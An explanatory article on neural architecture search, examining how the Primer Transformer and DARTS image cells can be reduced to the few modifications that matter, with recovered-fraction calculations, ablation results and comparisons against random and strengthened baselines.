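# Reducing machine-discovered neural network architectures to the few changes that matter

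## Architecture search and what it means to reduce its results

Neural architecture search automates the design of neural networks. A program proposes many candidate designs, trains each one for a while, scores them and keeps the best. Researchers have tried this since at least the late 1980s, but it drew wide attention only in 2017, when Barret Zoph and Quoc Le published a search driven by reinforcement learning. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari et al., 2023) reports that the field produced more than a thousand papers in two years.

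The winning designs tend to look complicated. *Primer* (So, Mańke et al., 2021) describes a search at Google that started from the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. A Transformer block takes 37 instructions in the search's vocabulary of operations, while the winning design, also called Primer, takes 53. Some of the new instructions multiply intermediate values by −1.12 for no apparent reason. Yet the paper traces most of the design's advantage to two small changes, and other researchers have done much the same for image-recognition networks found by search. Such a finding is called a reduction. How far to trust reductions matters beyond engineering because AI systems do a growing share of AI design, and people who want to oversee the results need to be able to say what changed and why.

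### Transformer blocks and convolutions

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for translation. A Transformer language model splits text into tokens (roughly, word fragments) and assigns each position a vector, which was 512 numbers long in the original base model. A stack of identically built blocks updates these vectors, and the model predicts the next token from the final vectors. In the version that language models use, each block has two sub-layers.

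Self-attention is the sub-layer that moves information between positions. Three learned matrices turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The output at each position is the weighted sum of the values:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

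Here $d_k$ is the length of a key. Without the division, long keys would produce large scores, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected push the softmax into a region where gradients nearly vanish and learning stalls. The base model runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each on vectors of length 64. A mask sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, so the model cannot use the text it is supposed to predict.

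The feed-forward sub-layer works on each position alone:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The first matrix expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and the second shrinks it back. The function $\max(0, x)$ between them, called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), is the block's activation function. It has to be nonlinear because otherwise the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix.

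The block also uses residual links and layer normalization. A residual link adds each sub-layer's input to its output, so the sub-layer only has to learn a correction. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each residual addition, but later models usually normalize before each sub-layer.

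Image networks rely more on convolutions. An image inside a network is a grid of positions with many channels, each holding one number per position. A standard convolution computes every output number as a learned weighted sum over a small window, such as 3×3 positions, and over all input channels. A depthwise convolution applies a separate small filter to each channel. A pointwise convolution mixes the channels at each position separately. The two in sequence make a separable convolution. *MobileNets* (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) calculates that a separable convolution needs $1/N + 1/K^2$ times as many multiply-and-add steps as a standard one, for $N$ output channels and a $K \times K$ window. In one of the paper's layers, with 512 channels in and out and a 3×3 window, the count falls from 462 million to 52.3 million.

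Text has one dimension, so there the window is a short run of positions. A depthwise convolution of width $R$ in a language model computes, for position $i$ and channel $c$,

$$y_{i,c} = \sum_{p=0}^{R-1} W_{p,c}\, x_{i-p,c}$$

which reaches only backwards, for the same reason that attention has a mask. It adds very little to the model's size. With width 3 on a 64-channel head it has 192 weights, where a standard convolution with 64 outputs would have 12,288.

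### The three parts of a search

Every search has a search space, which is the set of designs it can propose. It has a search method, which decides what to try next. And it has some way to score a design without paying for a full training run. White and colleagues state the underlying problem as

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(w, a)$$

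The goal is to find the architecture $a$ in the space $\mathcal{A}$ that has the lowest loss (error) on held-out data after training has found its best weights $w^*$. The inner problem, finding $w^*$, takes the most compute because each new $a$ needs a new training run.

So and colleagues used regularized evolution, which keeps a population of designs, 100 in their case. At each step it draws ten at random, copies the best, makes one random change to the copy (such as deleting or inserting an instruction), adds the result to the population and discards the oldest member.

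*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), short for differentiable architecture search, places all candidate operations at every open position in the network and blends their outputs with adjustable weights. Gradient descent alternates between fitting the network's ordinary weights to training data and fitting the blending weights to held-out data. At the end, the method keeps the operations with the largest blending weights and discards the rest. It searches and scores candidates in the same process, without training any of them separately.

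Architecture searches save compute by scoring candidates after shortened training or at reduced size. So and colleagues wanted the lowest perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after 24 hours on a TPUv2, one of Google's AI chips. They let candidates train for at most 7 hours, by which time a plain Transformer gets to within 90% of its 24-hour perplexity. They also set four earlier checkpoints, and only the better half of the candidates continued past each one. The average candidate took about 1.1 hours. The search tried about 25,000 candidates, and the researchers then retrained the top 100 to choose the winner. Liu and colleagues searched with a network of 8 cells for 50 passes over the data, then built the final network from 20 cells, with more channels, and trained it for 600 passes. Such searches favor architectures that do well early and at small scale, which may not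 be the ones that do best when fully trained at full size.

### Searching over cells and searching over programs

The search space limits what there is to find. Most image-recognition searches work on a cell, a small graph of operations that the search designs once and then stacks many times. The best-known layout comes from DARTS. Its cell has two inputs (the outputs of the two preceding cells), four intermediate nodes, and an output that joins the four nodes' results together. Each intermediate node sums two incoming connections from two different earlier nodes. That makes eight active connections out of fourteen possible ones, and each carries one operation from a list of seven types:

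- separable convolution, 3×3 or 5×5
- dilated separable convolution, 3×3 or 5×5 (the filter skips positions to cover a wider area)
- max pooling or average pooling over a 3×3 window
- a skip connection, which passes its input through unchanged

Liu and colleagues also list an eighth type, "zero", which stands for no connection, so counts in the literature differ. The $k$-th node has $k+1$ possible sources and picks two of them, with seven choices of operation for each, which gives

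$$\prod_{k=1}^{4} \frac{k(k+1)}{2} \cdot 7^2 \approx 10^9$$

possible cells. A full design needs two: a normal cell, and a reduction cell that halves the image resolution at one third and two thirds of the network's depth. (This "reduction" has nothing to do with the kind in the heading.) The total is therefore about $10^{18}$ designs. That is a huge number, but every one of them consists of parts that human experts had already designed and found useful, so most of what the search decides is wiring.

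Primer's search worked at a lower level. Its vocabulary holds 39 basic operations, such as addition, exponentials, maximum and matrix multiplication. A program has to build self-attention from these, while ReLU is the maximum with its constant set to 0. This freedom allows many unusable programs. In a random sample of programs as long as the Transformer, 78% became numerically unstable within five minutes of training, so the search started from a population of copies of the Transformer. The vocabulary also reflects human choices. It includes squaring and depthwise convolution of width 3 as single operations, so neither had to be built from smaller pieces.

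Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used even simpler building blocks. They searched for entire learning algorithms, starting from empty programs and using 65 operations at the level of high-school mathematics. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, with the search space restricted to make the task easier, only about one random program in ten million matched a standard method.

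### Defining a reduction

Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022), in *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, complain that researchers mostly compare searched networks by final accuracy, and so may not know what a search has found. A reduction is an attempt to find out. Let $B$ be a baseline design and $D$ the discovered one, and let them differ by modifications $m_1, \dots, m_n$. Write $L(\cdot)$ for the loss after training under the same conditions. For a subset $S$ of the modifications, the recovered fraction is

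$$F(S) = \frac{L(B) - L(B+S)}{L(B) - L(D)}$$

$S$ reduces $D$ if $S$ is small and $F(S)$ is close to 1. "Close" has no agreed cutoff. The fraction can exceed 1 if some of the modifications left out of $S$ were harmful.

For example, in one set of runs by So and colleagues on Nvidia V100 chips, the Transformer reached a perplexity of 37.19, Primer reached 35.06, and a Transformer with only the two main changes reached 35.16, so $F = 2.03/2.13 \approx 0.95$. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and computing $F$ from the loss also gives 0.95.) The reported spreads for the two modified designs are 0.15 and 0.13, so the fraction is uncertain by roughly 0.09, and these runs alone are not enough to tell whether the two changes give nearly all of the gain or all of it. When $D$ is only slightly better than $B$, the denominator is small and the fraction becomes close to meaningless. This is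 a concern for image cells, where differences are often small. Liu and colleagues averaged ten training runs of their final network because results on their image dataset vary so much even with an identical setup.

Applying this definition requires judgment about which baseline to use and how to divide the differences from it into separate changes. Primer has an obvious baseline because its search started from the Transformer. A DARTS search starts with every operation weighted equally, so the analyst has to choose a baseline, and might compare the winning cell with a hand-designed network or with cells drawn at random. For Primer, So and colleagues sorted the differences between the Transformer and Primer programs into seven named modifications and a handful of leftovers, but someone else might have divided them differently.

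The idea is older than Primer and also applies outside neural networks. *Analysing differences between algorithm configurations through ablation* (Fawcett and Hoos, 2016) studied logic, optimization and planning solvers whose many parameters an automatic tool had tuned. In all five scenarios studied, changing between one and four parameters accounted for more than 95% of the gain over the default configuration.

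### Insertion and removal tests

Seven modifications have 128 subsets, and training each subset several times usually takes too much compute. The usual shortcut is to test one modification at a time. An insertion test adds $m$ to the baseline and measures $L(B) - L(B+m)$. A removal test, or ablation, takes $m$ out of the discovered design and measures $L(D-m) - L(D)$. In both cases, a positive number means that the modification helps. The two tests give the same result if the modifications' effects add up, but they can give very different results if two modifications have overlapping effects.

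Real and colleagues named their tests "knock-ins" and "knock-outs" after experiments in molecular biology that add or disable genes. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) traces the term "ablation" in computing to Allen Newell, who argued for removing parts of a complex system to learn what each contributes, since even its builders often don't know.

Ablation has a second meaning in work on the inner mechanisms of neural networks. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes it as setting a component's output to zero or to its average value in a trained network, which measures how much that particular network relies on the component. A removal test in architecture research retrains the network from scratch without the modification, so the remaining parts can compensate for its absence. A trained network can therefore depend on a component that a retrained network would do fine without.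 Removal also often means substitution. A network can't be expected to work without an activation function, so a removal test on a new activation puts the old one back.

### Which changes matter, why they help, and why the search picked them

Insertion and removal tests identify the changes that matter but don't explain why they help. To explain that, researchers need a proposed mechanism and an experiment that could prove it wrong. The experiment might measure how training progresses with and without the change, or use a small artificial task that isolates one ability.

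A search can pick a change for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Primer's multiplications by −1.12 made no meaningful difference to quality, but they stayed because nothing selected against them. Real and colleagues found that evolved programs sometimes set a quantity such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) through an arbitrary-looking expression that happened to give a good value on the search tasks but did not carry over to others.

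The most direct evidence on the search's choices comes from rerunning it under different conditions. When Real and colleagues gave their search only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a ReLU with random noise added to its input, a known remedy for scarce data. With 800 examples none of 30 did, so the scarcity explains the choice. In another experiment, where the task was to distinguish ten classes of image, 24 of 30 runs came to compute the learning rate from the average of the network's weights, compared with none of 30 in the control. Real and colleagues wrote that they did not know the reason for this preference. For Primer even the preference is uncertain, because So and colleagues ran the full-scale search, which took about 1,146 days of chip time, only once. We don't know how often squared ReLU would turn up in repeated runs.

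## Insertion and removal tests on the Primer Transformer

The program produced by the Primer search is easier to study than the search. In their paper, So and colleagues printed the program in full and tested most of its named changes one at a time in two codebases. They recommended two of the changes and call a Transformer with just those two Primer-EZ. How strong this reduction is depends a good deal on what they dropped before measuring it and on which Transformer they used for comparison.

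### How the search reached Primer

The candidates were programs made of operations from TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks. Each program defined one block, and a stack of such blocks made a language model. Each instruction consisted of an operation, one or two inputs and, if needed, a constant or an output size. So and colleagues divided the Transformer into ten subprograms that could call one another and that matched the concepts people use to describe it, such as self-attention, softmax, layer normalization and ReLU. The starting population consisted of copies of this program.

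This division affects what evolution can easily find. All eight attention heads make their queries, keys and values with the same projection subprogram, so one instruction inserted there changes 24 projections at once. Each of the two changes in Primer-EZ required only one insertion into the starting program: a squaring step at the end of the ReLU subprogram, and a depthwise convolution at the end of the projection subprogram. The paper doesn't trace Primer's ancestry, so the search may have taken more steps to reach them. But each candidate differed from its parent by one random mutation, so evolution is much more likely to find a mutation that helps immediately than a set of mutations that only help together. A search of this kind should tend to produce designs whose changes can be separated.

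The setup also explains the unusual value −1.12. All instructions in a program share two constants. The Transformer uses 0 as the ReLU threshold and 0.125 as the attention factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$ for heads of length 64. One type of mutation replaces a constant $c$ with $c \cdot 10^X + Y$, where $X$ and $Y$ are drawn from a standard normal distribution. By the end of the search, the two constants were −1.12 and −0.57.

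The search task was to predict text from the One Billion Word Benchmark (LM1B), in sequences of at most 64 tokens, with models of 32 to 38 million parameters (learned weights). The four checkpoints, called hurdles, came after about 14, 41, 95 and 203 minutes of training. Half of the candidates dropped out at each hurdle, so each stretch of training could be twice as long as the previous one for the same total compute. The hurdles reduced the compute needed for the search by a factor of 6.25, and the 7-hour limit reduced it by a further factor of 3.43, for a combined factor of about 21. Adding a fifth hurdle would have moved the first one to under ten minutes, when So and colleagues found the scores too noisy.

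Candidates competed on equal training time, not an equal number of steps, so a change that slows each step can still win if the model learns enough more per step. The two changes in Primer-EZ slow training on a TPUv2 from 22.4 to 21.0 steps per second, but the model needs less than half the compute to match the Transformer's final quality.

In a small trial (10 chips for 10 hours), the search from random programs went so badly that So and colleagues call it infeasible. Most random programs soon became numerically unstable. The paper gives no breakdown of the causes, but the list of operations suggests some. It includes exponentials, squares, reciprocals and running products, and nothing forces a random program to keep its values in range. Applying the exponential twice to 5 gives about $10^{64}$, while the standard 32-bit format can only hold numbers up to about $3 \times 10^{38}$. Stacking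 blocks makes the problem worse because each block feeds its output to the next. The Transformer keeps its values in range with normalization and the division inside the softmax, and a random program would have to include something similar by chance.

An earlier search for translation models had already shown that the starting point matters. In *The Evolved Transformer*, So, Liang and Le (2019) searched over ready-made parts, such as whole attention layers, and ran each version of the search three times. The best designs reached an average perplexity of 4.50 when the population started from the Transformer and 5.23 when it started from random designs. Hurdles, which the same paper introduced, mattered much less. Without them, every candidate got the same amount of training, and searches that started from the Transformer reached between 4.53 and 4.61. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer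 Architectures* (2019) describes this "warm starting" from the Transformer as a way to find better models faster. The drawback of warm starting is that the search mostly explores designs similar to the Transformer.

### What happened to each change

Before running the main comparisons, So and colleagues removed some of the changes from the program that the search found. In most of their results, "Primer" refers to this reduced version.

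| Change | Finding | In the tested Primer? | In Primer-EZ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared ReLU | helps in every test | yes | yes |
| Depthwise convolution after the Q, K and V projections | helps in every test | yes | yes |
| Shared weights for Q and K | generally hurts | yes, except at 1.9 billion parameters | no |
| Normalization after the feed-forward sub-layer | helps in some cases | yes | no |
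| Custom normalization formula | not always effective | yes | no |
| 12X feed-forward projection | large gain in small models, less in larger ones | no | no |
| Gating after the softmax | helps, but only works at a fixed sequence length | no | no |
| Leftovers, such as multiplying by −1.12 | no meaningful difference | no | no |

Squared ReLU replaces $\max(0, x)$ in the feed-forward sub-layer with $\max(0, x)^2$. So and colleagues call it the most effective change. For large inputs, ReLU and its smooth relatives GELU and Swish grow in proportion to $x$, while squared ReLU grows with $x^2$. It is closely related to gated linear units (GLUs), which multiply one learned projection of the input by another. The ReGLU variant computes $Ux \odot \max(Vx, 0)$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If $U$ and $V$ are the same matrix, this equals $\max(Ux, 0)^2$. They think squared ReLU captures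 the benefit of gating without the extra matrix. In their comparison of 110-million-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web text, it did better than ReGLU and SwiGLU, another gated variant.

The search may not have found squared ReLU in this exact form. The printed instruction list gives the threshold as −0.57, which would make the function $\max(x, -0.57)^2$, but the paper's diagrams show a threshold of 0. If the list is right, squared ReLU is a simplified version of what the search found.

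The paper's name for the second change is multi-dconv-head attention (MDHA). It adds one line to the code that produces queries, keys and values:

```
def make_head(x, W, f):     # run for Q, K and V in every head
    h = matmul(x, W)        # the Transformer's usual projection
    return causal_depthwise_conv(h, f, width=3)   # the new line
```

Each query, key and value becomes a channel-by-channel mix of the projections at its own position and the two positions before it. This plausibly helps by giving attention direct access to neighboring tokens. In the 35-million-parameter model, the filters add about 28,000 weights, less than 0.1% of the total. Wider depthwise filters and standard convolutions gave no improvement and in several cases made results worse.

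So and colleagues also tried the usual order for a separable convolution, with the depthwise step before the projection, and report that it is less effective. The evidence is thin, because the difference in final perplexity is smaller than the spread between runs. Perplexity was 34.34 (spread 0.10) with the usual order and 34.26 (spread 0.12) with the projection first. The speedup factors, 1.54 and 1.76, look further apart because the Transformer improves very slowly late in training, so a small difference in perplexity corresponds to a large difference in compute.

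The 12X projection makes the vectors passed between blocks shorter (384 numbers instead of 512) and the hidden layer of the feed-forward sub-layer wider (4,608 instead of 2,048). It "improves results dramatically" at about 35 million parameters, the size used in the search, but helps less in larger models, so the paper leaves it out of both Primer and Primer-EZ. Gating after the softmax attaches a learned number to each position that attention can draw on. These numbers only fit sequences of one length, so this change was removed too.

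Of the remaining changes, sharing weights means that Primer computes the queries from the keys with one extra matrix, $Q = KW$, instead of from the block's input. Primer also normalizes the output of the feed-forward sub-layer instead of its input. The custom normalization is a strange case. Layer normalization divides by the square root of the average of $(x_j - \mu)^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's $d$ entries, and Primer averages $x_j(x_j - \mu)$ instead. But

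$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j(x_j - \mu) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} (x_j - \mu)^2$$

because the deviations $x_j - \mu$ add up to zero. In exact arithmetic the two formulas give the same network. Any measured difference must come from rounding or from chance variation between training runs, which fits the finding that this change is "not always effective".

The leftover instructions are harmless for similar reasons. Primer multiplies each head by −1.12 right after the convolution, but the filter's weights can cancel this. It also adds each sub-layer's output to the residual link twice, but the weights before it can learn to produce half as much. Three instructions compute a maximum that nothing else in the program uses, so TensorFlow never runs them. Careful readers can therefore discount some of the program's apparent complexity without training a model.

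### Testing the changes in two codebases

So and colleagues ran insertion and removal tests on six of the seven named changes, leaving out the gating. They used LM1B and models of about 35 million parameters. They measured the relative change in perplexity, again with positive values for changes that help.

They ran both tests in Tensor2Tensor, the codebase they had used for the search, and again in T5, a separate Google codebase, so each change had four results. Of the six changes, only squared ReLU, the convolution and the 12X projection helped in all four. They excluded the 12X projection because its results were weaker at larger sizes, which left squared ReLU and the convolution.

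The main criterion was therefore whether a change transfers between codebases. This is sensible, because when Sharan Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published Transformer modifications in one shared codebase in 2021, most of the reported gains disappeared or were within the noise (cited in Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*). Tensor2Tensor and T5 differ in how they split text into tokens and represent positions, but they are not very independent, since the tests in both used the same dataset, model size, optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and learning-rate schedule. A change that only works with that optimizer, or only on short sentences, could pass all four tests.

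The training settings came from earlier work on Transformers, and nobody retuned them for Primer. If anything, this favored the baseline.

The paper shows the results of these tests as bar charts without exact figures, and it doesn't test pairs of changes systematically. The comparisons between complete designs are more useful for judging the size of the effects.

### How much of the gain the two changes recover

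On the search task itself, in Tensor2Tensor on TPUv2 chips, the plain Transformer reached a perplexity of 35.44. A Transformer with only the convolution reached 34.26, Primer reached 33.77 and Primer-EZ reached 33.53. The fraction of Primer's gain that Primer-EZ recovers is

$$F = \frac{35.44 - 33.53}{35.44 - 33.77} = \frac{1.91}{1.67} \approx 1.14$$

The reported spreads are 0.30 for the Transformer, 0.15 for Primer and 0.09 for Primer-EZ. If these are independent errors, the uncertainty in $F$ is about 0.12. So Primer-EZ did about as well as Primer, and the runs are only weak evidence that it did better.

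The convolution alone recovers $1.18/1.67 \approx 0.71$ of the gain, with an uncertainty of about 0.11. Adding squared ReLU to it lowers perplexity by a further 0.73, or another 0.44 of the gain. By these numbers, the convolution seems more important, although So and colleagues call squared ReLU the most effective change. Both can be true if the effects overlap, because the change added first is credited with the shared part. The paper gives no exact figure for squared ReLU alone in this setting.

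The same calculation works for the other settings where the paper reports all three designs. PG19 is a collection of books. The step counts give the baseline's training length, and the other designs get the same amount of compute.

| Setting | Transformer | Primer | Primer-EZ | Recovered fraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LM1B, Tensor2Tensor, TPUv2 | 35.44 | 33.77 | 33.53 | 1.14 ± 0.12 |
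| LM1B, Tensor2Tensor, V100 | 37.19 | 35.06 | 35.16 | 0.95 ± 0.09 |
| LM1B, T5, TPUv2 | 23.30 | 22.71 | 22.62 | 1.15 ± 0.07 |
| C4, T5, 525,000 steps | 20.61 | 19.82 | 19.83 | 0.99 |
| C4, T5, 1 million steps | 19.82 | 19.07 | 19.07 | 1.00 |
| PG19, T5, 525,000 steps | 16.39 | 15.96 | 15.84 | 1.28 |
| PG19, T5, 1 million steps | 15.83 | 15.31 | 15.37 | 0.88 |

(Perplexities from different codebases are not comparable, because the codebases split text into tokens differently.)

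The C4 results are the most convincing. Because So and colleagues had selected the two changes using LM1B, good results on LM1B partly reflect that selection. C4 was new data, the models were three times as large at 110 million parameters, and Primer-EZ matched Primer almost exactly. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs for C4 or PG19, but on LM1B in the same codebase the spreads were 0.02 to 0.03. If the C4 runs varied about as much, the uncertainty in those two fractions would be roughly 0.05. The PG19 results should be read more cautiously. The fraction there fell from 1.28 to 0.88 during training, mostly because Primer's gain was only about half a point of perplexity, so small differences between Primer and Primer-EZ changed the ratio a lot.

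These fractions are less impressive than they look, because the tested Primer differs from Primer-EZ in only three ways. Sharing weights generally hurts, the changed normalization formula is mathematically the same as the one it replaces, and the changed position of the normalization helps only sometimes. Removing all three could hardly have done much harm.

None of the fractions measures Primer-EZ against the program that the search found, which also had the 12X projection and the gating. Both improved perplexity on the search task, so at 35 million parameters, the two changes in Primer-EZ would probably recover a clearly smaller share of the original program's gain. So and colleagues dropped the other two for good practical reasons, since they wanted changes that work in larger models and on texts of any length. Their reduction therefore shows which changes are worth using elsewhere, but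 it doesn't explain why the original program won the search.

### Larger models and stronger baselines

The plain Transformer in these comparisons uses ReLU and standard layer normalization, and by 2021 people had already improved on both. The paper therefore includes a strengthened baseline called Transformer++, which has SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalization. On C4 with the shorter training run, Transformer++ reached a perplexity of 20.03. That is 0.58 better than the plain Transformer, while Primer was 0.79 better. Changes that people had designed by hand thus gave about 73% of Primer's gain. On LM1B the share was closer to 45% in two of the three settings. (In the third, Transformer++ varied too much between runs to be informative.)

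The choice of baseline matters even more for the largest savings the paper reports. This table gives the design So and colleagues used in each case and the saving, expressed as a speedup factor over the named baseline.

| Setting | Design tested | Baseline | Saving in compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 million parameters, C4 | Primer and Primer-EZ | plain Transformer | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| 145 million, C4 | squared ReLU only | Synthesizer | 1.7 to 2.0 times |
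| 550 million, C4 | the two Primer-EZ changes | Switch Transformer | about 1.5 times |
| 537 million, C4 | Primer | original T5 | 4.2 times |
| 537 million, C4 | Primer | strengthened T5 | 2 times |
| 1.9 billion, private dataset | Primer without shared Q and K | Transformer with GELU | 3 times |

Synthesizer and Switch Transformer are variants of the Transformer. Synthesizer produces its attention weights without comparing queries with keys, and Switch Transformer sends each token through only part of the network. The Synthesizer experiment is useful because it tests squared ReLU alone. In the shorter run, squared ReLU lowered perplexity by 0.80, about as much as both changes together lowered it in the ordinary Transformer.

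At 537 million parameters, the original T5 design reached a perplexity of 13.25 after a million training steps, which took 15,700 chip-hours. Primer reached the same perplexity in 3,800 chip-hours, hence the factor of 4.2. But the strengthened T5 needed only 4,600, about 3.4 times fewer than the original, without architecture search. Primer's advantage over the strengthened T5 at this perplexity is therefore only about 1.2 times. The advantage grows to 2 times at a perplexity of 12.69, the strengthened T5's final result, which took that design 16,500 chip-hours and Primer 8,300.

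The factor depends on the target because a model of fixed size improves more and more slowly. The baseline uses most of its compute on its last small improvements, and a slightly better design can reach the same quality without that slow final stage. Researchers could "game" such comparisons by training the baseline for longer than necessary, as So and colleagues acknowledge. They copied T5's published training setup to avoid suspicion of this.

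They also made a comparison that avoids this problem, by varying the size of the models and looking at the best size for each amount of compute. They combined three depths, three vector lengths and three feed-forward widths, for models from 23 to 385 million parameters. For each architecture the loss $l$ followed a power law in compute $c$, $l = a c^{-k}$, with about the same exponent $k$ and a different $a$. Setting the losses of the Transformer and Primer equal gives

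$$a_T\, c_T^{-k} = a_P\, c_P^{-k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{c_T}{c_P} = \left(\frac{a_T}{a_P}\right)^{1/k}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the amount of compute. If the pattern continues, Primer saves a constant fraction of the compute at any scale, although the absolute saving grows. This result is more modest than the growing factors at fixed size, but it is probably a better guide for planning a large training run.

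The largest experiment, at 1.9 billion parameters, also tested whether lower perplexity improves performance on tasks such as question answering. The models received one worked example per task and no further training. With a third of the baseline's compute, Primer did significantly better than the fully trained baseline on 5 of 27 tasks, worse on 1 and about the same on 21. With equal compute, it did better on 15 and worse on 2. The significance tests compare five saved versions of each model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs. The baseline used GELU rather than SwiGLU, and the earlier comparisons suggest that a stronger baseline would have reduced Primer's threefold compute saving.

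Neither this experiment nor the one at 537 million parameters included Primer-EZ, so the direct evidence that two changes are enough ends at 110 million parameters. The Switch Transformer experiment is larger, but it had no full Primer for comparison, so it shows only that the two changes help. The insertion and removal tests stop at about 35 million parameters. The 12X projection passed every test at that size but became less useful in larger models. Squared ReLU may weaken as well. At 1.2 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found only a small advantage over SwiGLU, and it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of modifications they tested.

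The reduction may also be specific to models that predict the next token. In a brief test, So and colleagues tried masked language modeling, where a model fills in missing pieces of text. They used an encoder-decoder design, in which one stack of blocks reads the input and another produces the output. Putting the Primer-EZ changes in the decoder and the Transformer++ changes in the encoder gave a loss of 1.787, compared with 1.792 for Transformer++ throughout and 1.838 for the plain Transformer. On three other tasks, the model with Primer-EZ scored higher on one, lower on another and about the same on the third. With one training run per design, these results are not evidence that adding Primer-EZ improves on Transformer++.

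### Comparison with the Evolved Transformer

The Evolved Transformer, the winner of the 2019 search, shows how a searched design can lose its advantage when efficiency is measured differently. That search scored each candidate after a fixed number of training steps, regardless of how long the steps took. On translation, So and colleagues reported that a large Evolved Transformer matched the Transformer's quality with half as many arithmetic operations.

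In the Primer experiments, the Evolved Transformer also did well at an equal number of steps, reaching a perplexity of 19.37 on C4 after a million steps, compared with 19.82 for the plain Transformer. But its steps were slow because each of its layers has fewer weights than a Transformer layer, so it needs more layers to match the Transformer's size, and the chip has to process them one after another. In the time the Transformer took to complete 525,000 steps, the Evolved Transformer completed 351,000 and reached a perplexity of 20.79, slightly worse than the Transformer's 20.61. Its speedup factor on C4 was 0.89 for the shorter run and 0.98 for the longer one, meaning that it needed slightly more compute than the Transformer. On LM1B it kept a speedup of 1.23, compared with 1.72 for Primer in the same codebase.

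So and colleagues attribute Primer's better result partly to scoring candidates by training time and partly to a more open search space. The 2019 space allowed about $7 \times 10^{115}$ designs, but the only Primer modifications it could express were changes in layer sizes. That search could move or replace an attention layer but not edit it, so it could not put a convolution inside one.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Evolved Transformer. The 2019 search produced it for translation, with an encoder and a decoder, but the later tests used only the decoder, on a different task.

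## Random baselines and statistics over thousands of searched image cells

A DARTS cell has no obvious baseline like Primer's, and its details may not matter. The null hypothesis for a reduction is that any cell from the same search space would do about as well after the same training, which would leave hardly any gain to explain.

Researchers have run most of the tests on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Its test set has 10,000 images, so 0.1 percentage points of accuracy correspond to ten images.

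### Random search and random sampling

Random search keeps the best of many random designs, while random sampling reports their average performance, which is easier to beat.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, ran random search for nine GPU-days, about as much compute as they used to rerun DARTS. Their program drew cells from the DARTS search space, trained each for one pass over the data, continued training the best quarter for four times as long, and repeated this up to a limit of 300 passes. It tried more than 700 cells, and the best one had an average test error of 3.03% over ten full training runs. Liu and colleagues had reported 2.76% for DARTS and 3.29% for random search, but their random search had tried only 24 cells. About half of DARTS's apparent advantage therefore came from a weak baseline.

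Li and Talwalkar also combined random search with weight sharing, in which all candidate cells use one set of weights. For each batch of images, the program picks a random cell and updates only the weights that cell uses. It can then score thousands of cells without training each one separately. The best of six independent runs produced a cell with an error of 2.85%, close to the 2.78% that DARTS reached in their rerun. The six runs had an average error of 2.92%, and the worst had 3.00%.

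DARTS results also varied between searches. Four searches produced cells with errors from 2.77% to 3.05%, and the cell that ranked first after 100 passes over the data ranked last after 600. The networks also differed in size, with 2.2 million weights for the early-stopping winner, 3.3 million for DARTS and 4.3 million for the weight-sharing winner. Differences of one or two tenths of a percentage point in such a comparison are therefore weak evidence about wiring.

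In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) ran each search method ten times with different random seeds, trained each resulting cell from scratch for 600 passes over the training data, and compared the results with those of single randomly sampled cells.

| Source of the cells | Mean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | p-value against random cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
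| NAO | 96.86% | below 0.005 |
| ENAS | 96.79% | 0.01 |
| DARTS | 96.62% | 0.20 |
| Random sampling | 96.44% | – |

NAO searches with a model that predicts performance, and ENAS uses reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues write that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling. Their p-values for image cells contradict this, since NAO and ENAS beat random sampling by more than chance would explain. The gains are less than half a percentage point.

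The published DARTS cell reached 97.15% accuracy when Yu and colleagues retrained it, while the best of the ten cells from their own DARTS searches reached 96.80%. Liu and colleagues had run several searches and published the best cell, so an explanation of why it works may not apply to the cells DARTS usually finds.

A small gain over random cells can mean that all cells are about equally good, or that the search is bad at finding the better ones. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues used NAS-Bench-101, a table of the measured accuracy of all 423,624 cells in a smaller search space. The average cell there reaches 90.93% and the best 95.06%, so the cells do differ in quality. The three search methods averaged only 91.83% to 92.59%.

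Weight sharing was a large part of the problem. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings through 0 for unrelated ones to 1 for identical ones. It was 0.195 between the ranking by shared weights and the true ranking, so shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. When NAO and ENAS used true accuracies from the table instead, their averages rose to 93.08% and 93.54%. The estimated chance of beating random search on the same budget rose from 62% to 92% for NAO and from 7% to 90% for ENAS. A tie between search and random sampling is therefore weak evidence about the cells themselves.

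### How much the choice of cell matters

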